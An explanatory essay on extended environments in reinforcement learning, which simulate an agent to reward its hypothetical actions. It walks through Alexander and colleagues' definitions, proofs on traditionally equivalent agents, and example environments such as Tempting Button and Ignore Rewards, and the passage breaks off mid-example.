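# Self-reflection in reinforcement learning agents: acting on what one would do in other circumstances

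## What self-reflection means for a reinforcement learning agent

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. An agent is self-reflective if it acts on what it would do in other circumstances, as well as on what it has observed and what rewards it has received. Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021), in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, introduce the idea with an obstacle course. In an ordinary course, spikes might appear if you step on a certain button, and you will work that out after enough time. In the other kind of course, there is no button, but spikes appear if you *would* step on one if it were there. Because nothing you did set off the spikes, you are unlikely to find the pattern by reviewing what has happened to you, and would have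 to think about what you would do.

Alexander and colleagues published the final version of the paper in the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* in November 2022. It is about the second kind of course and what it takes to do well there. Such a course might be a problem for a learning program because of the information available to the program.

### The loop between agent and environment

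A reinforcement learning agent is a decision-making program that takes turns with its environment, which is everything outside the program. Each turn, the environment sends the agent a percept, which consists of a numerical reward and an observation, and the agent responds with an action. The history is the sequence of percepts and actions so far, ending with the latest percept. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action based on the history, and this rule may involve chance.

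Alexander and colleagues define an agent as a function from histories to actions. The topic of self-reflection depends on this definition. Because a function has a value for every input, there is a fact about what the agent would do after any history, including histories it will never experience.

Take a corridor in which each stretch of floor is either bare or has a button in it. The agent can go straight on or go around. Going straight over bare floor earns +1. Going straight over a button brings up the spikes, for a reward of −1. Going around wastes the turn and earns 0 in either case. Three turns might run like this:

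| Turn | Observation | Action | Reward that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bare floor | straight on | +1 |
| 2 | button | straight on | −1 |
| 3 | button | around | 0 |

When the agent makes its third choice, its history consists of a percept (reward 0, bare floor), the action "straight on", a percept (reward +1, button), the action "straight on" again, and a percept (reward −1, button). The first reward is 0 because nothing has happened yet. The policy maps this whole history to the action "around".

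The three rewards add up to 0. Most learning algorithms instead aim for a high return, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length survey of the field, defines as the sum of the rewards from some turn onwards, with each later reward multiplied by one more power of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the return from turn 1 over these three turns is 1 − 0.9 + 0 = 0.1. The agent's task is to find a policy with the highest possible expected return, usually starting without any description of the environment.

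### How ordinary agents learn

Value-based learners estimate how good each action is and then pick the best. Q-learning, the standard example, keeps a table of numbers Q(s, a), one for each pair of a situation s and an action a. Each number estimates the return the agent will get if it takes action a in situation s and acts as well as it can from then on. After every turn the agent corrects the entry for the action it has just taken:

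Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward that followed, s′ is the next situation, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and η is the learning rate, which sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Suppose all entries start at 0, η is 0.5, γ is 0.9, and the agent goes straight on whenever two actions tie. Turn 1 raises the entry for "bare floor, straight on" to 0.5. Turn 2 lowers the entry for "button, straight on" to −0.5. At turn 3 the agent meets a button again and goes around, because the entry for "around" is still 0, which is now higher than the entry for "straight on". The reward is 0, but bare floor comes next and its best entry is 0.5, so "button, around" rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. The entry for "bare floor, around" stays at 0 because the agent has not tried it. A Q-learner usually takes a random action a small fraction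 of the time to make sure that it eventually tries everything. A deep Q-network, or DQN, works on the same principle but computes the Q-values with a neural network instead of looking them up in a table.

Policy-gradient learners adjust the policy directly. The policy has numerical parameters (in practice, the weights of a neural network) and assigns a probability to each action. When an action leads to a better return than expected, the algorithm changes the parameters to make that action more probable in that situation; when the return is worse than expected, it makes the action less probable. Suppose the agent is initially equally likely to go straight over a button or around it, with a separate preference score for each action. It goes straight on at turn 2, and the return from there is −1 when it had expected 0. One update with step size 1 lowers the score for going straight on by 0.5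 and raises the score for going around by 0.5, so the probability of going straight over a button falls from 50% to about 27%. A2C (advantage actor-critic) and PPO (proximal policy optimization) are both policy-gradient methods. Each also learns an estimate of the expected return, which it uses to judge whether a return is better or worse than expected, and PPO discourages any single update from changing the policy very much.

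These methods differ, but they learn from the same kind of data. In the first version of their paper, from October 2021, Alexander and colleagues describe a practical agent as having two operations, acting and then training on a transition. A transition consists of the previous observation, the action taken, the reward and the next observation. Everything in it actually occurred, so it doesn't include what the agent would have done had the floor looked different. Even the maximum in the Q-learning rule, which ranges over actions the agent has not taken yet, uses only estimates shaped by earlier transitions.

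### The definition, and what it leaves out

Alexander and colleagues call an agent self-reflective if it bases its actions on rewards, observations and "considerations of its own hypothetical behavior". A hypothetical action is one the agent would take in response to a history other than its actual one. For example, the corridor floor is bare at turn 1, so the action the agent would take at turn 1 if the floor had a button is hypothetical.

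The definition is informal and depends heavily on the word "considerations", but it doesn't specify which processes inside a program would count as considering. Alexander and colleagues leave this open and propose measuring self-reflection from outside, by how much reward an agent collects when rewards depend on its hypothetical actions. This measure can always differ from the property they define.

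Self-reflection is thinking about what one would do in other circumstances. It is easily confused with thinking about what would have happened if one had acted otherwise. For example, the agent hit the spikes at turn 2, and it would have received 0 if it had gone around. That is a fact about the corridor and holds for any agent placed there. An agent can learn such facts through model-based reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which it first estimates how the environment responds to each action in each situation and then plans with those estimates. But even a perfect model of how floors and spikes behave would not tell us whether *this* agent would go around a button, because that depends on the agent, and another agent in the same corridor might act differently.

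Researchers who work on language models also speak of self-reflection, and usually mean that a model reads over a draft it has written, or a task it has attempted, notes the faults and tries again. The model is then examining something that it did produce. An agent can be very good at this, and learn a great deal from its own past mistakes, while taking no account at all of what it would do after a history that never came about. (A language model that worked out how it would answer a prompt nobody had given it, and acted on the result, would come much closer to the sense meant here.)

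The definition also has nothing to do with consciousness. In the first version of the paper, Alexander and colleagues remark that a reinforcement learning agent "merely acts and trains and does not officially know anything". A short program that runs its own action rule on a made-up history and uses the output could meet the definition, and few people would think it conscious. The first version does touch on selfhood when it quotes an article on consciousness by Maguire, Moser and Maguire (2016), who hold that people come to understand themselves as selves because a competitive social life makes them model their own actions. Alexander and colleagues also suggest an evolutionary reason why self-reflection might be useful, whether or not it involves conscious experience. If relatives have nearly the same policy, then an organism that deals with its relatives is in an environment whose reactions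 depend, roughly, on its own policy, and it may do better by asking "What would I do in this other person's position?"

### What is hard to predict, and for whom

Alexander and colleagues call an environment extended if, roughly, it can simulate the agent and base rewards and observations on the result. They argue that to perform well, an agent usually has to pay attention to whatever its rewards and observations depend on. In an extended environment, that can include what the agent would do in other circumstances, and an agent that ignores this will often find its rewards and observations unpredictable.

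The corridor shows how this can happen. In a modified version, the floor is always bare, and each turn the corridor runs a copy of the agent to test whether it would go straight on if there were a button. If it would, the spikes come up and the reward is −1; if it would go around, the reward is +1. The agent's actual action doesn't affect the reward. Suppose the agent is a DQN that, before any training, would go straight over a button. It goes straight on and gets −1, then tries going around and gets −1 again. But its estimates for bare floor and for buttons come from one neural network, so training on bare floor also changes what it would do at a button. Suppose that after the second update it would go around one. It goes straight on again and gets +1. The first and third turns now have the same observation and action in the agent's record but opposite rewards, so from the record alone the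 corridor looks noisy. The learning rule will credit the +1 to going straight on, even though that action didn't cause it.

The corridor has no noise. Its rule fits in one sentence, and anyone who could run a copy of the agent could have predicted all three rewards. The corridor is difficult only for an agent that looks solely at what has happened.

Even for that agent, "unpredictable" is sometimes too strong. A tabular Q-learner that starts untrained in the rebuilt corridor never meets a button, so its table entries for buttons keep their initial values. If it would go straight over a button on the first turn, then, ignoring random exploration, it would do so on every turn. Its reward is therefore always −1, which is easy to predict. The agent's problem is that none of the actions it tries changes the reward, and its past experience doesn't show what would.

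An agent can also do well here without any self-reflection. The Q-learner that went through the three turns in the table above has already learned to go around buttons. If it is moved to the rebuilt corridor, it collects +1 a turn because of a habit it picked up elsewhere. Alexander and colleagues grant that very simple agents can perform well in simplistic environments by dumb luck, so their claim is about average performance across many extended environments. A corridor that brings up the spikes for agents that would go *around* a button would punish the same habit, and no fixed habit will suit every corridor one could build. I think the claim is plausible in this form, but it rests on what seems difficult and is not a proof. An agent's hypothetical actions might still earn high rewards without the agent ever considering them.

 

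The claim is plausible in this form, but it rests on what seems difficult for an agent and is not a proof.

Alexander and colleagues use an analogy to explain why self-reflection should help. In a hypothetical game, the rules depend on the contents of a box, which change from one playthrough to the next. The player may look inside, and looking does not affect how the game proceeds. A player who never looks can still try to infer the rules from the way the game goes, but a player who looks has an obvious advantage. In an extended environment, the player takes the place of the box. The rules depend on what the player would do, so an agent can learn about them by examining itself.

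The analogy is imperfect because looking into the box takes no computation, whereas a program must compute its own hypothetical actions. Looking also leaves the contents of the box unchanged, but an agent that finds it would walk straight over a button can change so that it would go around, which is how it gets rid of the spikes in the rebuilt corridor. In Newcomb's problem, a philosophical puzzle, a predictor fills a box according to the choice it expects the player to make, so what the player finds also depends on what the player would do.

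## Environments that can simulate the agent

An extended environment is an ordinary environment with one more input, the agent itself. Alexander and colleagues start from a fixed finite set of actions and a fixed finite set of observations. Write x for a percept (r, o), where r is the reward and o the observation, and y for an action. The agent π turns the history x₁y₁x₂y₂…xₙ into its nth action, yₙ. The environment is a function μ that produces the percepts:

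| | Ordinary environment | Extended environment |
|---|---|---|
| First percept | x₁ = μ(⟨⟩) | x₁ = μ(π, ⟨⟩) |
| Later percepts | xₙ₊₁ = μ(x₁y₁…xₙyₙ) | xₙ₊₁ = μ(π, x₁y₁…xₙyₙ) |
| Agent's actions | yₙ = π(x₁y₁…xₙ) | yₙ = π(x₁y₁…xₙ) |

Here ⟨⟩ is the empty sequence, before anything has happened. In both cases the two functions alternate, producing an infinite sequence x₁y₁x₂y₂… of percepts and actions.

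Because the whole function π goes into μ, the environment can evaluate π on any history at all before it produces a percept. The rebuilt corridor, where the floor is always bare and the spikes come up for agents that would go straight over a button, is easy to write this way. Let h be the history up to the agent's latest choice, and let h′ be the same history with "button" in place of "bare floor" in the last percept. If the agent then takes action y,

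μ(π, h y) = (−1, bare floor) if π(h′) = straight on, and (+1, bare floor) otherwise.

The agent's actual action y doesn't appear on the right-hand side. An ordinary environment is the special case in which μ doesn't use π.

Many programs simulate their environment. Game-playing programs that use Monte Carlo tree search, for example, try out many continuations of a game before they move. Alexander and colleagues describe extended environments as the dual of this, in which the environment simulates the agent.

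### What the extra input changes

When μ and π are both deterministic, the extended environment doesn't need the history as an input, because it can reconstruct the history from π and the turn number n. It computes x₁ from μ(π, ⟨⟩), then y₁ from π(⟨x₁⟩), then x₂ from μ(π, x₁y₁), and so on up to turn n. Alexander and colleagues keep the history in the definition anyway, because it matches the intuition that an environment reacts to events and makes the two definitions easy to compare. If μ or π is random, the same agent can have different histories by turn n, so the history can't be reconstructed from π and n alone.

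An agent built for ordinary environments can run unchanged in an extended one. In both columns of the table's last row, π takes in percepts and returns actions, and its definition doesn't depend on what μ receives.

For any single agent, an extended environment is indistinguishable from some ordinary one. If π is fixed, μ(π, ·) is a function from sequences of percepts and actions to percepts, which is all an ordinary environment is. The agent π has the same experience in μ as in this ordinary environment, μ_π, so its experience can never prove that the environment is simulating it. But μ_π can be very complicated. In the rebuilt corridor it contains the agent's entire action rule, and if the agent is a DQN, that includes a neural network and the procedure that trains it. To predict the rewards from experience alone, the DQN would have to infer its own program from a sequence of +1s and −1s.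 In this sense, extended environments often look unpredictable.

When one agent replaces another, the new agent faces the same μ in an ordinary environment but a different μ_π in an extended one. In the rebuilt corridor, for example, μ_π gives −1 for every action if π always goes straight on, and +1 if π always goes around buttons.

It is therefore very important that we can swap agents. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which discusses agents that are part of the world they reason about, points out that considering different agents for a problem already requires dividing the universe into an agent and a remainder with a hole for the agent, "which is most of the work". The definition of an extended environment assumes this division. It also puts the new agent in two places, since that agent both chooses the actions and runs in the simulation.

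### Why rewinding is no substitute

Alexander and colleagues argue that an ordinary environment may not be able to get the same effect without simulation. It could send the agent down one path, record what it does, return to its own earlier state and send the agent down a second path. But the agent would still remember the first path, and this memory might change what it does on the second.

An ordinary environment can add to the agent's history but can't remove anything from it. Suppose a corridor tests the agent at turn 1 by showing it a button, with the percept (0, button), and the agent goes straight on. The corridor then resets itself and shows a bare floor. This reveals what the agent does at a button, but the agent's history at its next choice is ⟨(0, button), straight on, (0, bare floor)⟩. If the corridor had run a copy of the agent in secret, the history would be just ⟨(0, bare floor)⟩,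 and π may return a different action for it.

The same problem comes up with real programs, which usually store what they have learned in internal memory, such as neural network weights, instead of rereading their whole history each turn. In the first version of the paper, Alexander and colleagues note that training the actual agent on a made-up history would alter this memory and defeat the purpose. Their code therefore lets the environment make separate copies of the agent.

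Rewinding would work on an agent that responds only to the latest observation, since it has no memory of the first path. It would also work if the environment could restore the agent's memory along with its own state, but ordinary environments don't have that much access to the agent.

An ordinary environment has a second limit, which better rewinding wouldn't remove. It determines the percepts, but the agent chooses the actions. If the agent never goes around a button, rewinding can't produce a history in which it has just gone around one. A simulation can start from such a history, because a history is just an input to π.

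### Possible and impossible histories

Alexander and colleagues call a history x₁y₁…xₙ *possible* for an agent π if π(x₁y₁…xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i from 1 to n − 1, meaning that each action in the history is the one π would have taken at that point. Any other history is *impossible* for π. For an agent that always goes around buttons, ⟨(0, button), around, (0, button)⟩ is possible and ⟨(0, button), straight on, (−1, button)⟩ is impossible. Every continuation of the second history is also impossible.

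Whether a history is possible for the agent depends only on the actions in it. In the rebuilt corridor, h′ is possible even though this corridor never shows a button, because the agent really took every action in h′. A history consisting of a single percept is possible for every agent, since it contains no actions.

Most histories are impossible for a given agent. If there are two actions, 2ⁿ⁻¹ different sequences of actions fit between n given percepts, and the agent would take exactly one of them. With 11 given percepts, only one history in 1,024 is possible. Almost all of the function π therefore describes what the agent would do in situations it could never reach.

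These definitions assume that the agent is deterministic. If an agent has some chance of taking any action at any point, as a Q-learner with random exploration does, no history is impossible for it.

Two agents π₁ and π₂ are *traditionally equivalent* if π₁(s) = π₂(s) for every history s that is possible for π₁. Alexander and colleagues prove that this relation is symmetric, even though the definition mentions only the histories possible for π₁. Suppose π₁ is equivalent to π₂, but the two agents differ on some history that is possible for π₂. Take the shortest such history. The agents agree on all of its earlier stages, so π₁ would take the same actions in it as π₂. The history is therefore possible for π₁ as well, so the two agents must agree on it, which is a contradiction.

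Traditionally equivalent agents have identical interactions with any ordinary environment. The first percept doesn't depend on the agent, so both agents receive the same one. A history with one percept is possible for both, so both take the same action. The environment then receives the same input in both cases and returns the same second percept, and the argument repeats for every later turn. Alexander and colleagues write out this induction for one pair of agents, but it works for any equivalent pair.

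The converse is also true. Suppose π₁ and π₂ differ on a history s that is possible for π₁. An ordinary environment can send the percepts of s in order, whatever the agent does, and then give a reward of 1 only if the full record is s followed by π₁'s action. Then π₁ gets the reward and π₂ doesn't. So two agents are traditionally equivalent exactly when no ordinary environment can separate them.

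### Two agents that differ only where neither can go

Alexander and colleagues use a very simple extended environment to separate two such agents. Fix an observation o and two different actions, a and b, and let s be the history

s = ⟨(0, o), b, (0, o)⟩

in which the agent observed o, took action b and observed o again, with no reward either time. Before the first turn, the environment runs the agent on s. If π(s) = a, the first percept is (1, o). Otherwise it is (0, o). Every later percept is (0, o), whatever the agent does.

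The agent π₁ takes action a after every history. The agent π₂ takes b after s and a after every other history. Both take a after ⟨(0, o)⟩, but s has b at that point, so s is impossible for both of them. They differ only after s, so they are traditionally equivalent.

| | π₁ | π₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Action after ⟨(0, o)⟩ | a | a |
| Action after s | a | b |
| First percept | (1, o) | (0, o) |
| Actions actually taken | a, a, a, … | a, a, a, … |
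| Total reward | 1 | 0 |

The two agents do the same thing on every turn but get different rewards because of one action that neither will ever take.

The example proves that rewards can depend on impossible histories, but π₁ gets its reward without considering anything, so the example doesn't show whether self-reflection is valuable.

The same proposition also shows that traditionally equivalent agents can differ in overall score, a weighted sum of an agent's total rewards across extended environments. The proof puts almost all the weight on an environment like the one above, a weighting that Alexander and colleagues admit is unreasonable. They suggest that under a reasonable weighting, an agent that does well on average would still need to consider how it would act after doing "the one thing I would never ever do". Whether they are right depends on how much weight goes to environments that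 use impossible histories, and the proposition does not settle this.

### What an observer can and cannot predict

Suppose someone has to forecast how π₁ and π₂ will score in this environment, using only records of their behavior in ordinary ones. Both agents produce the same record in every ordinary environment, so collecting more records or testing the agents in more varied ordinary environments doesn't help. Any forecast based only on these records must be the same for both agents, and will be wrong for at least one of them.

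Every deterministic agent with at least two available actions belongs to infinitely many pairs like this. Changing its action in a history that is impossible for it produces a different agent that is traditionally equivalent to the original, and there are infinitely many such histories.

But this problem arises only with impossible histories. The reward in the rebuilt corridor depends on h′, which is possible for the agent. A tester could take a fresh copy of the agent, lead it through the same percepts in an ordinary environment and show it a button at the end. With enough ordinary tests, the tester could therefore predict the agent's score in that corridor. To find out what an agent does after s, the tester would have to analyse its program or run it on a history it could never produce, as the extended environment does.

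### Whether the question has an answer

The question "What would I do after doing what I would never do?" has an answer for a program, even though it may seem to suppose a contradiction. A history is a piece of data, and π returns an action for it even if it contains actions π would not have chosen. The environment can run π on s, which contains b, without supposing that π takes b after ⟨(0, o)⟩.

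For example, if the untrained Q-learner from the original corridor, with the same settings and no random exploration, sees a button on its first turn, it goes straight on because its two entries tie. Every history in which it went around that button is therefore impossible for it. But a copy of it can still be trained on the made-up history ⟨(0, button), around, (+1, button)⟩. The learning rule raises the copy's entry for "button, around" to 0.5, above the 0 for going straight on, so the copy goes around the next button. If the reward in the history is 0 instead of +1, both entries stay at 0 and the copy goes straight on. The Q-learner wasn't designed for these cases, but its learning rule covers them because it applies to any action, whether or not the agent would have chosen it.

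A program could also check its history and stop with an error if it finds an action it would not have taken. It would then have no action for that history, so it wouldn't count as an agent, since the definition requires an action for every history.

What an agent would do after an action it would never take is less clear when the agent is a person. In their conclusion, Alexander and colleagues compare impossible histories to simulating what an agent that would never jump off a bridge would do immediately after jumping. What a person would do next might depend on whether they slipped, were confused or had changed their mind. A program in this framework receives only the history as input, and the history lists the action without its cause.

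Decision theorists face a harder question that sounds similar, which is how an agent should reason about what would happen if it took an action that it will in fact reject. Agents often consider such actions when deciding what to do. If the agent's decision is the output of a fixed function f on the input x, this means supposing that f(x) = c when f(x) is something else. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) describes this as logically impossible, though it may seem conceptually possible to the agent before it chooses, and expresses the hope that we can derive its implications anyway. *Embedded Agency* raises the same difficulty by asking how an agent that can know it will take $10 over $5 should reason about what would happen if it took the $5.

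The environment that separates π₁ and π₂ avoids this difficulty because it changes the input but not the function. The difficulty returns if we read the question as "What would I do next if I were the kind of agent that does b?" Many agents take b after ⟨(0, o)⟩ but differ in what they do next, so the question doesn't determine which of them to consider.

### If an agent is only its behaviour

So far an agent has been a function on all histories. Suppose instead that we define an agent only by what it does after the histories that are possible for it. Then π₁ and π₂ are two descriptions of one agent, and there is no fact about what this agent would do after s. The environment above is no longer well defined, because it would have to give a single agent a first reward of both 1 and 0. The rebuilt corridor is still well defined, because it evaluates the agent only on possible histories.

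One could also identify the agent with its program. Alexander and colleagues treat two programs as the same agent if they return the same action for every history, even if one is much faster, and their definition of a computable extended environment requires it to produce the same percepts for both. The code for the first version of their paper, however, includes an environment that counts the steps the agent's program takes to act and rewards quick responses, and another that calls the program repeatedly to check that it returns the same action each time. These rewards depend on features that a function from histories to actions doesn't have.

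| What an agent is | Are π₁ and π₂ different agents? | What rewards can depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Its behaviour on possible histories | No | Its actions after possible histories |
| A function on all histories | Yes | Its actions after any history |
| A program | Yes | The same, and also such things as running time |

Game theorists have debated a similar question about strategies. A strategy specifies a move for every point at which the player might have to move, even points that the player's own earlier moves rule out. For example, a strategy that ends the game on the first move still specifies what the player would do on the third. In *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, Rubinstein (1991) argued that the conventional interpretation of a strategy is inconsistent with how game theorists use the term, and that this often causes confusion. The natural interpretation of a strategy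 as a plan of action doesn't explain why it includes a third move, since a player who plans to stop at once doesn't need to plan one.

The extra moves are useful in backward induction, which solves a game by working back from the last move to the first. *Agreeing on Decisions* (2013) notes that this method requires players to define what they would do in situations that never occur.

But much of the theory can do without them. Bonanno (2018), in *Behavior and deliberation in perfect-information games*, uses models in which each state records only the moves the players actually make. When it is a player's turn, the player has beliefs about what will follow each available action, and counts as rational unless they believe some other action would guarantee them more. Suppose that at every point the game reaches, the player to move is rational, has no false beliefs and is certain what would follow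 each choice. Bonanno shows that the players then reach the outcome of a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by deviating alone. He proves this for games in which nobody moves more than once, and explains how to extend it. With further conditions on what players believe about one another, he also recovers the outcomes of backward induction.

In these models, players choose according to what they expect to happen, so beliefs can replace hypothetical moves. An extended environment instead evaluates π directly. If the environment that separates π₁ and π₂ used a forecast of π(s) based only on the agents' behaviour in ordinary environments, it would give both agents the same reward.

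## Examples of rewards that depend on hypothetical actions

Alexander and colleagues published an open-source library of extended environments with their paper. The environments differ mainly in what situation they run a copy of the agent in, and so in what the agent needs to know about itself to do well.

### Tempting Button

Tempting Button is like the rebuilt corridor, except that some rooms contain a real button. The agent moves from room to room. A pseudo-random generator puts a button in 25% of the rooms, and the agent can see whether there is one. In a room with a button, pushing it gives a reward of +1 and any other action gives −1.

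In a room without a button, the agent's actual action has no effect. The reward depends on what a copy of the agent does when the environment adds a button to the copy's last observation. The agent gets −1 if the copy pushes the button and +1 if it does anything else.

| Room | What sets the reward | Push | Any other action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button (25%) | What the agent does | +1 | −1 |
| No button (75%) | What the agent would do at a button | −1 | +1 |

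A push brings in +1 at once and has no bad consequences then or later, since it doesn't change which rooms come next. Nevertheless, the agent does best if it never pushes. Suppose it pushes with probability p, whether the button is real or simulated. In a room with a button, its expected reward is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. In a room without one, it is (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p. The average over all rooms is

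¼(2p − 1) + ¾(1 − 2p) = ½(1 − 2p) = 0.5 − p.

An agent that always pushes therefore averages −0.5 per turn, and one that never pushes averages +0.5. An agent that decides by a fair coin toss at every button averages 0.

This result depends on 25% of the rooms having buttons. If a share q of the rooms had buttons, the same steps would give an average reward of (1 − 2q)(1 − 2p). Pushing would make no difference if exactly half of the rooms had buttons, and always pushing would be best if more than half did.

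If the agent can't predict where the buttons will be, no policy can average more than +0.5 per turn. Before the agent sees the next room, its policy determines whether it would push a button there, and this sets the reward whether or not a button appears. If it would push, the reward is +1 with probability 25% and −1 with probability 75%, an average of −0.5. If it wouldn't, the average is +0.5. Its actions don't affect later rooms, so no later gain can make up for pushing.

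### How four standard learners did

Alexander and colleagues ran four standard learning algorithms in Tempting Button for 100,000 steps, and repeated the test with five random seeds.

| Agent | Average reward per turn | Standard error | Implied rate of pushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | −0.449 | 0.0004 | 95% |
| DQN | −0.467 | 0.0014 | 97% |
| A2C | −0.498 | 0.0005 | 100% |
| PPO | −0.242 | 0.0079 | 74% |

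We calculated the last column, which Alexander and colleagues did not measure, by setting 0.5 − p equal to each average and solving for p. This assumes that p stays fixed for the whole run, but a learning agent's p changes as it trains, so PPO's 74% could be a steady rate or the average of a changing one. The small standard error suggests that PPO's five runs ended up close together, so it is unlikely that the algorithm learned to leave buttons alone in some runs and to push them in others.

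All four learners did worse than an agent that tosses a coin.

The Q-learner's 95% probably reflects its random exploration. In the first version of the paper, Alexander and colleagues set ε = 0.9, the learning rate to 0.1 and γ = 0.9. By the usual convention, ε is the share of turns on which the agent acts at random. With two actions, a Q-learner that otherwise always pushed would then push 55% of the time and average about −0.05. If ε is instead the share of turns on which it takes its highest-rated action, it would push 90% + 5% = 95% of the time, which fits the result. On this reading, the Q-learner had learned to push every button, and its average reward differed from −0.5 only because of its random actions.

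Experience gives these agents little reason to stop pushing, since every push of a real button earns +1. An agent that pushes 74% of the time gets −1 in about 74% of the buttonless rooms and +1 in the rest, so its average reward there is about −0.48 whatever action it tries. As in the rebuilt corridor, this variation looks like noise. An agent like A2C, which pushes almost every time, gets −1 in nearly all the buttonless rooms, so the penalty seems fixed.

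Value-based learners will tend to keep pushing, because they can converge only to ratifiable policies, which take only actions that are best given that the policy is being followed. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) restates this earlier convergence result. Whether an agent that understood the rules ought to turn down a sure +1 is a separate question.

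### A way to get +1 every turn

Tempting Button has a loophole that Alexander and colleagues don't discuss. A program places its buttons pseudo-randomly, using a fixed rule whose results only look random. An agent that worked out the rule would know in advance which rooms have buttons, so it could push every button that appeared where the rule put one and leave alone any that appeared elsewhere.

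Only the copy sees the second kind of button, because the environment edits it into the history. So the real agent pushes every real button, the copy never pushes, and the agent gets +1 every turn, twice what an agent gets by never pushing. Truly random buttons would close this loophole. None of the four learners seems to have found it, since their average rewards were all negative.

### Ignore Rewards

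In Ignore Rewards, the observation is always the same. After each action, the environment runs a copy of the agent on the same history with every reward set to 0. The agent gets +1 if the copy takes the action the agent just took, and −1 otherwise. To do well, an agent has to act as it would if it had never received any reward.

Alexander and colleagues point out that this seems paradoxical, and sum up the puzzle as "I ignore rewards because I'm rewarded for doing so." Suppose an agent guesses the rule and starts to ignore rewards on purpose, for as long as its rewards fit the guess. It is unclear whether this agent ignores rewards.

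We can answer the question by writing such an agent down. Let it take action a as long as every reward since the first percept has been +1, and action b otherwise. (The reward in the first percept is always 0.)

| Turn | Rewards the agent has seen | Agent's action | Copy's action | Reward that follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | a | a | +1 |
| 2 | 0, +1 | a | b | −1 |
| 3 | 0, +1, −1 | b | b | +1 |
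| 4 | 0, +1, −1, +1 | b | b | +1 |

At turn 2, the agent takes a because its reward confirmed the guess. The copy has seen only zero rewards, so it takes b. The environment penalizes the agent because its action depends on its rewards. From turn 3 on, the agent gets +1 every turn, but only because it has abandoned its guess and now does what the copy does.

An agent that ignores rewards gets the maximum reward on every turn. Suppose the agent sets all the rewards in its history to 0 and then applies some rule ρ for choosing actions. The copy receives a history in which the rewards are already 0, so it applies ρ to the same history as the agent and takes the same action. This holds for every ρ. A programmer might have built the agent this way precisely because it earns reward, but the environment only compares two outputs of π, so the reason the agent has this policy doesn't affect the reward.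 I think this removes the paradox for agents defined as functions, though it doesn't explain how an agent could come to ignore rewards by learning from them.

An agent can also succeed by luck. One example is a Q-learner whose table starts at 0, which never explores at random and which breaks ties by taking action a. Training on rewards of 0 leaves its table unchanged, so the copy takes a every turn. The real agent takes a at turn 1 and gets +1, which raises its entry for a above the others, so it keeps taking a. It earns the maximum reward even though it learns from every reward. A DQN may do worse because its network starts with random weights, so training on rewards of 0 changes its estimates and may change the copy's highest-rated action.

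An agent can do perfectly in Ignore Rewards and be useless in other environments. In *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, Alexander and Hutter (2021) study a score that adds up an agent's expected total rewards over all suitably bounded, computable ordinary environments, with more weight on simpler ones. Every environment has a mirror image with the sign of every reward reversed. If each environment has the same weight as its mirror image, an agent that ignores rewards scores 0, because it acts the same way in both and its expected total rewards cancel out.

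### Other ways to read "ignore rewards"

The phrase "reward the agent for ignoring rewards" is ambiguous, and Alexander and colleagues programmed two other versions of it. In one, "reward" means positive reward, as opposed to punishment. The other compares the agent's nth action with the nth action it would take in an environment where every reward is 0.

In the original version, the copy's history contains the real agent's actions, which the agent may have chosen because of its rewards. At turn 3 in the table above, for example, the copy's history contains the action a at turn 2, although the agent would have taken b there if its rewards had been 0. The history is therefore impossible for the agent. In the last version, the copy chooses its own actions from the beginning, so its history contains only actions the agent would have taken.

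A similar rule might be useful in computer games. Alexander and colleagues describe a technique from a 2022 paper by Alexander and Pedersen, in which a designer trains computer-controlled characters in an extended environment. The environment penalizes a character for acting differently from how it would if a certain player were invisible. The trained characters can see this player but generally act as if they couldn't. A guard might still react if the player was about to steal a treasure and the penalty for losing it was larger than the penalty for reacting.

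### Reverse History

In Reverse History, the environment runs its copy of the agent on the agent's history in reverse order. If the agent has the history x₁y₁x₂y₂x₃, the copy gets x₃y₂x₂y₁x₁, which is a valid input because it also starts and ends with a percept. The agent gets +1 if it acts as the copy does and −1 otherwise. To match the copy on purpose, the agent would have to know how the order of events affects its choices.

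Alexander and colleagues compare this to wearing a shock collar that goes off whenever you act differently from how you would act if time ran backwards. An experimenter could approximate it by ordering someone to speak backwards and punishing them for failing. But this person would still be living forwards and would hear their speech come out backwards. Someone for whom time really was reversed might act quite differently. Alexander and colleagues suggest that a test subject might have to speak forwards, like someone who hallucinates that their speech is backwards and wonders why their voice sounds so weird. They also allow that humans may be unable to do well at this, and say they intend their measure to extend beyond human levels of self-reflection.

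Reverse History is much easier for a program that ignores the order of events. An agent that bases its actions on how often it has received each reward gets the maximum reward, because reversing a history doesn't change the counts. So does an agent that always takes the same action. More generally, we can turn any rule ρ into an agent that gets the maximum reward without modelling how it would experience reversed time. We list all histories in some fixed order, and the agent applies ρ either to its history or to the reverse, whichever comes first in the list. The agent and its copy then always apply ρ to the same history.

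Reverse History takes far more computation to run than Ignore Rewards. Ignore Rewards can keep a single copy of the agent and train it on one more transition each turn, with the reward set to 0. Reverse History has to train a new copy on the entire reversed history every turn, because the latest events must come first and an agent's actions can depend on the order in which it was trained. Over 100,000 turns, this comes to about 5 billion training steps, compared with about 100,000 for Ignore Rewards. In the first version of their library, Alexander and colleagues found a practical form for 23 of 25 environments. The exceptions were Reverse History and an environment based on déjà vu, which inserts new events into the middle of the copy's history. They marked both as slow and left them out of their tests.

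### Incentivize Learning Rate

In Incentivize Learning Rate, the environment makes a copy of the agent with half the learning rate and runs it on the agent's real history. It gives a reward of +1 if the agent's latest action matches the copy's and −1 if it doesn't. To do well deliberately, an agent has to know how quickly it learns and what it would do if it learned more slowly. Alexander and colleagues take this as a sign that extended environments can give agents an incentive to learn about their own internal mechanisms.

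Suppose a Q-learner with a learning rate of 0.5 and γ = 0 has taken action a three times and received +1, +1 and −1. Its copy has a learning rate of 0.25. The entry for the only other action, b, is still 0 in both tables.

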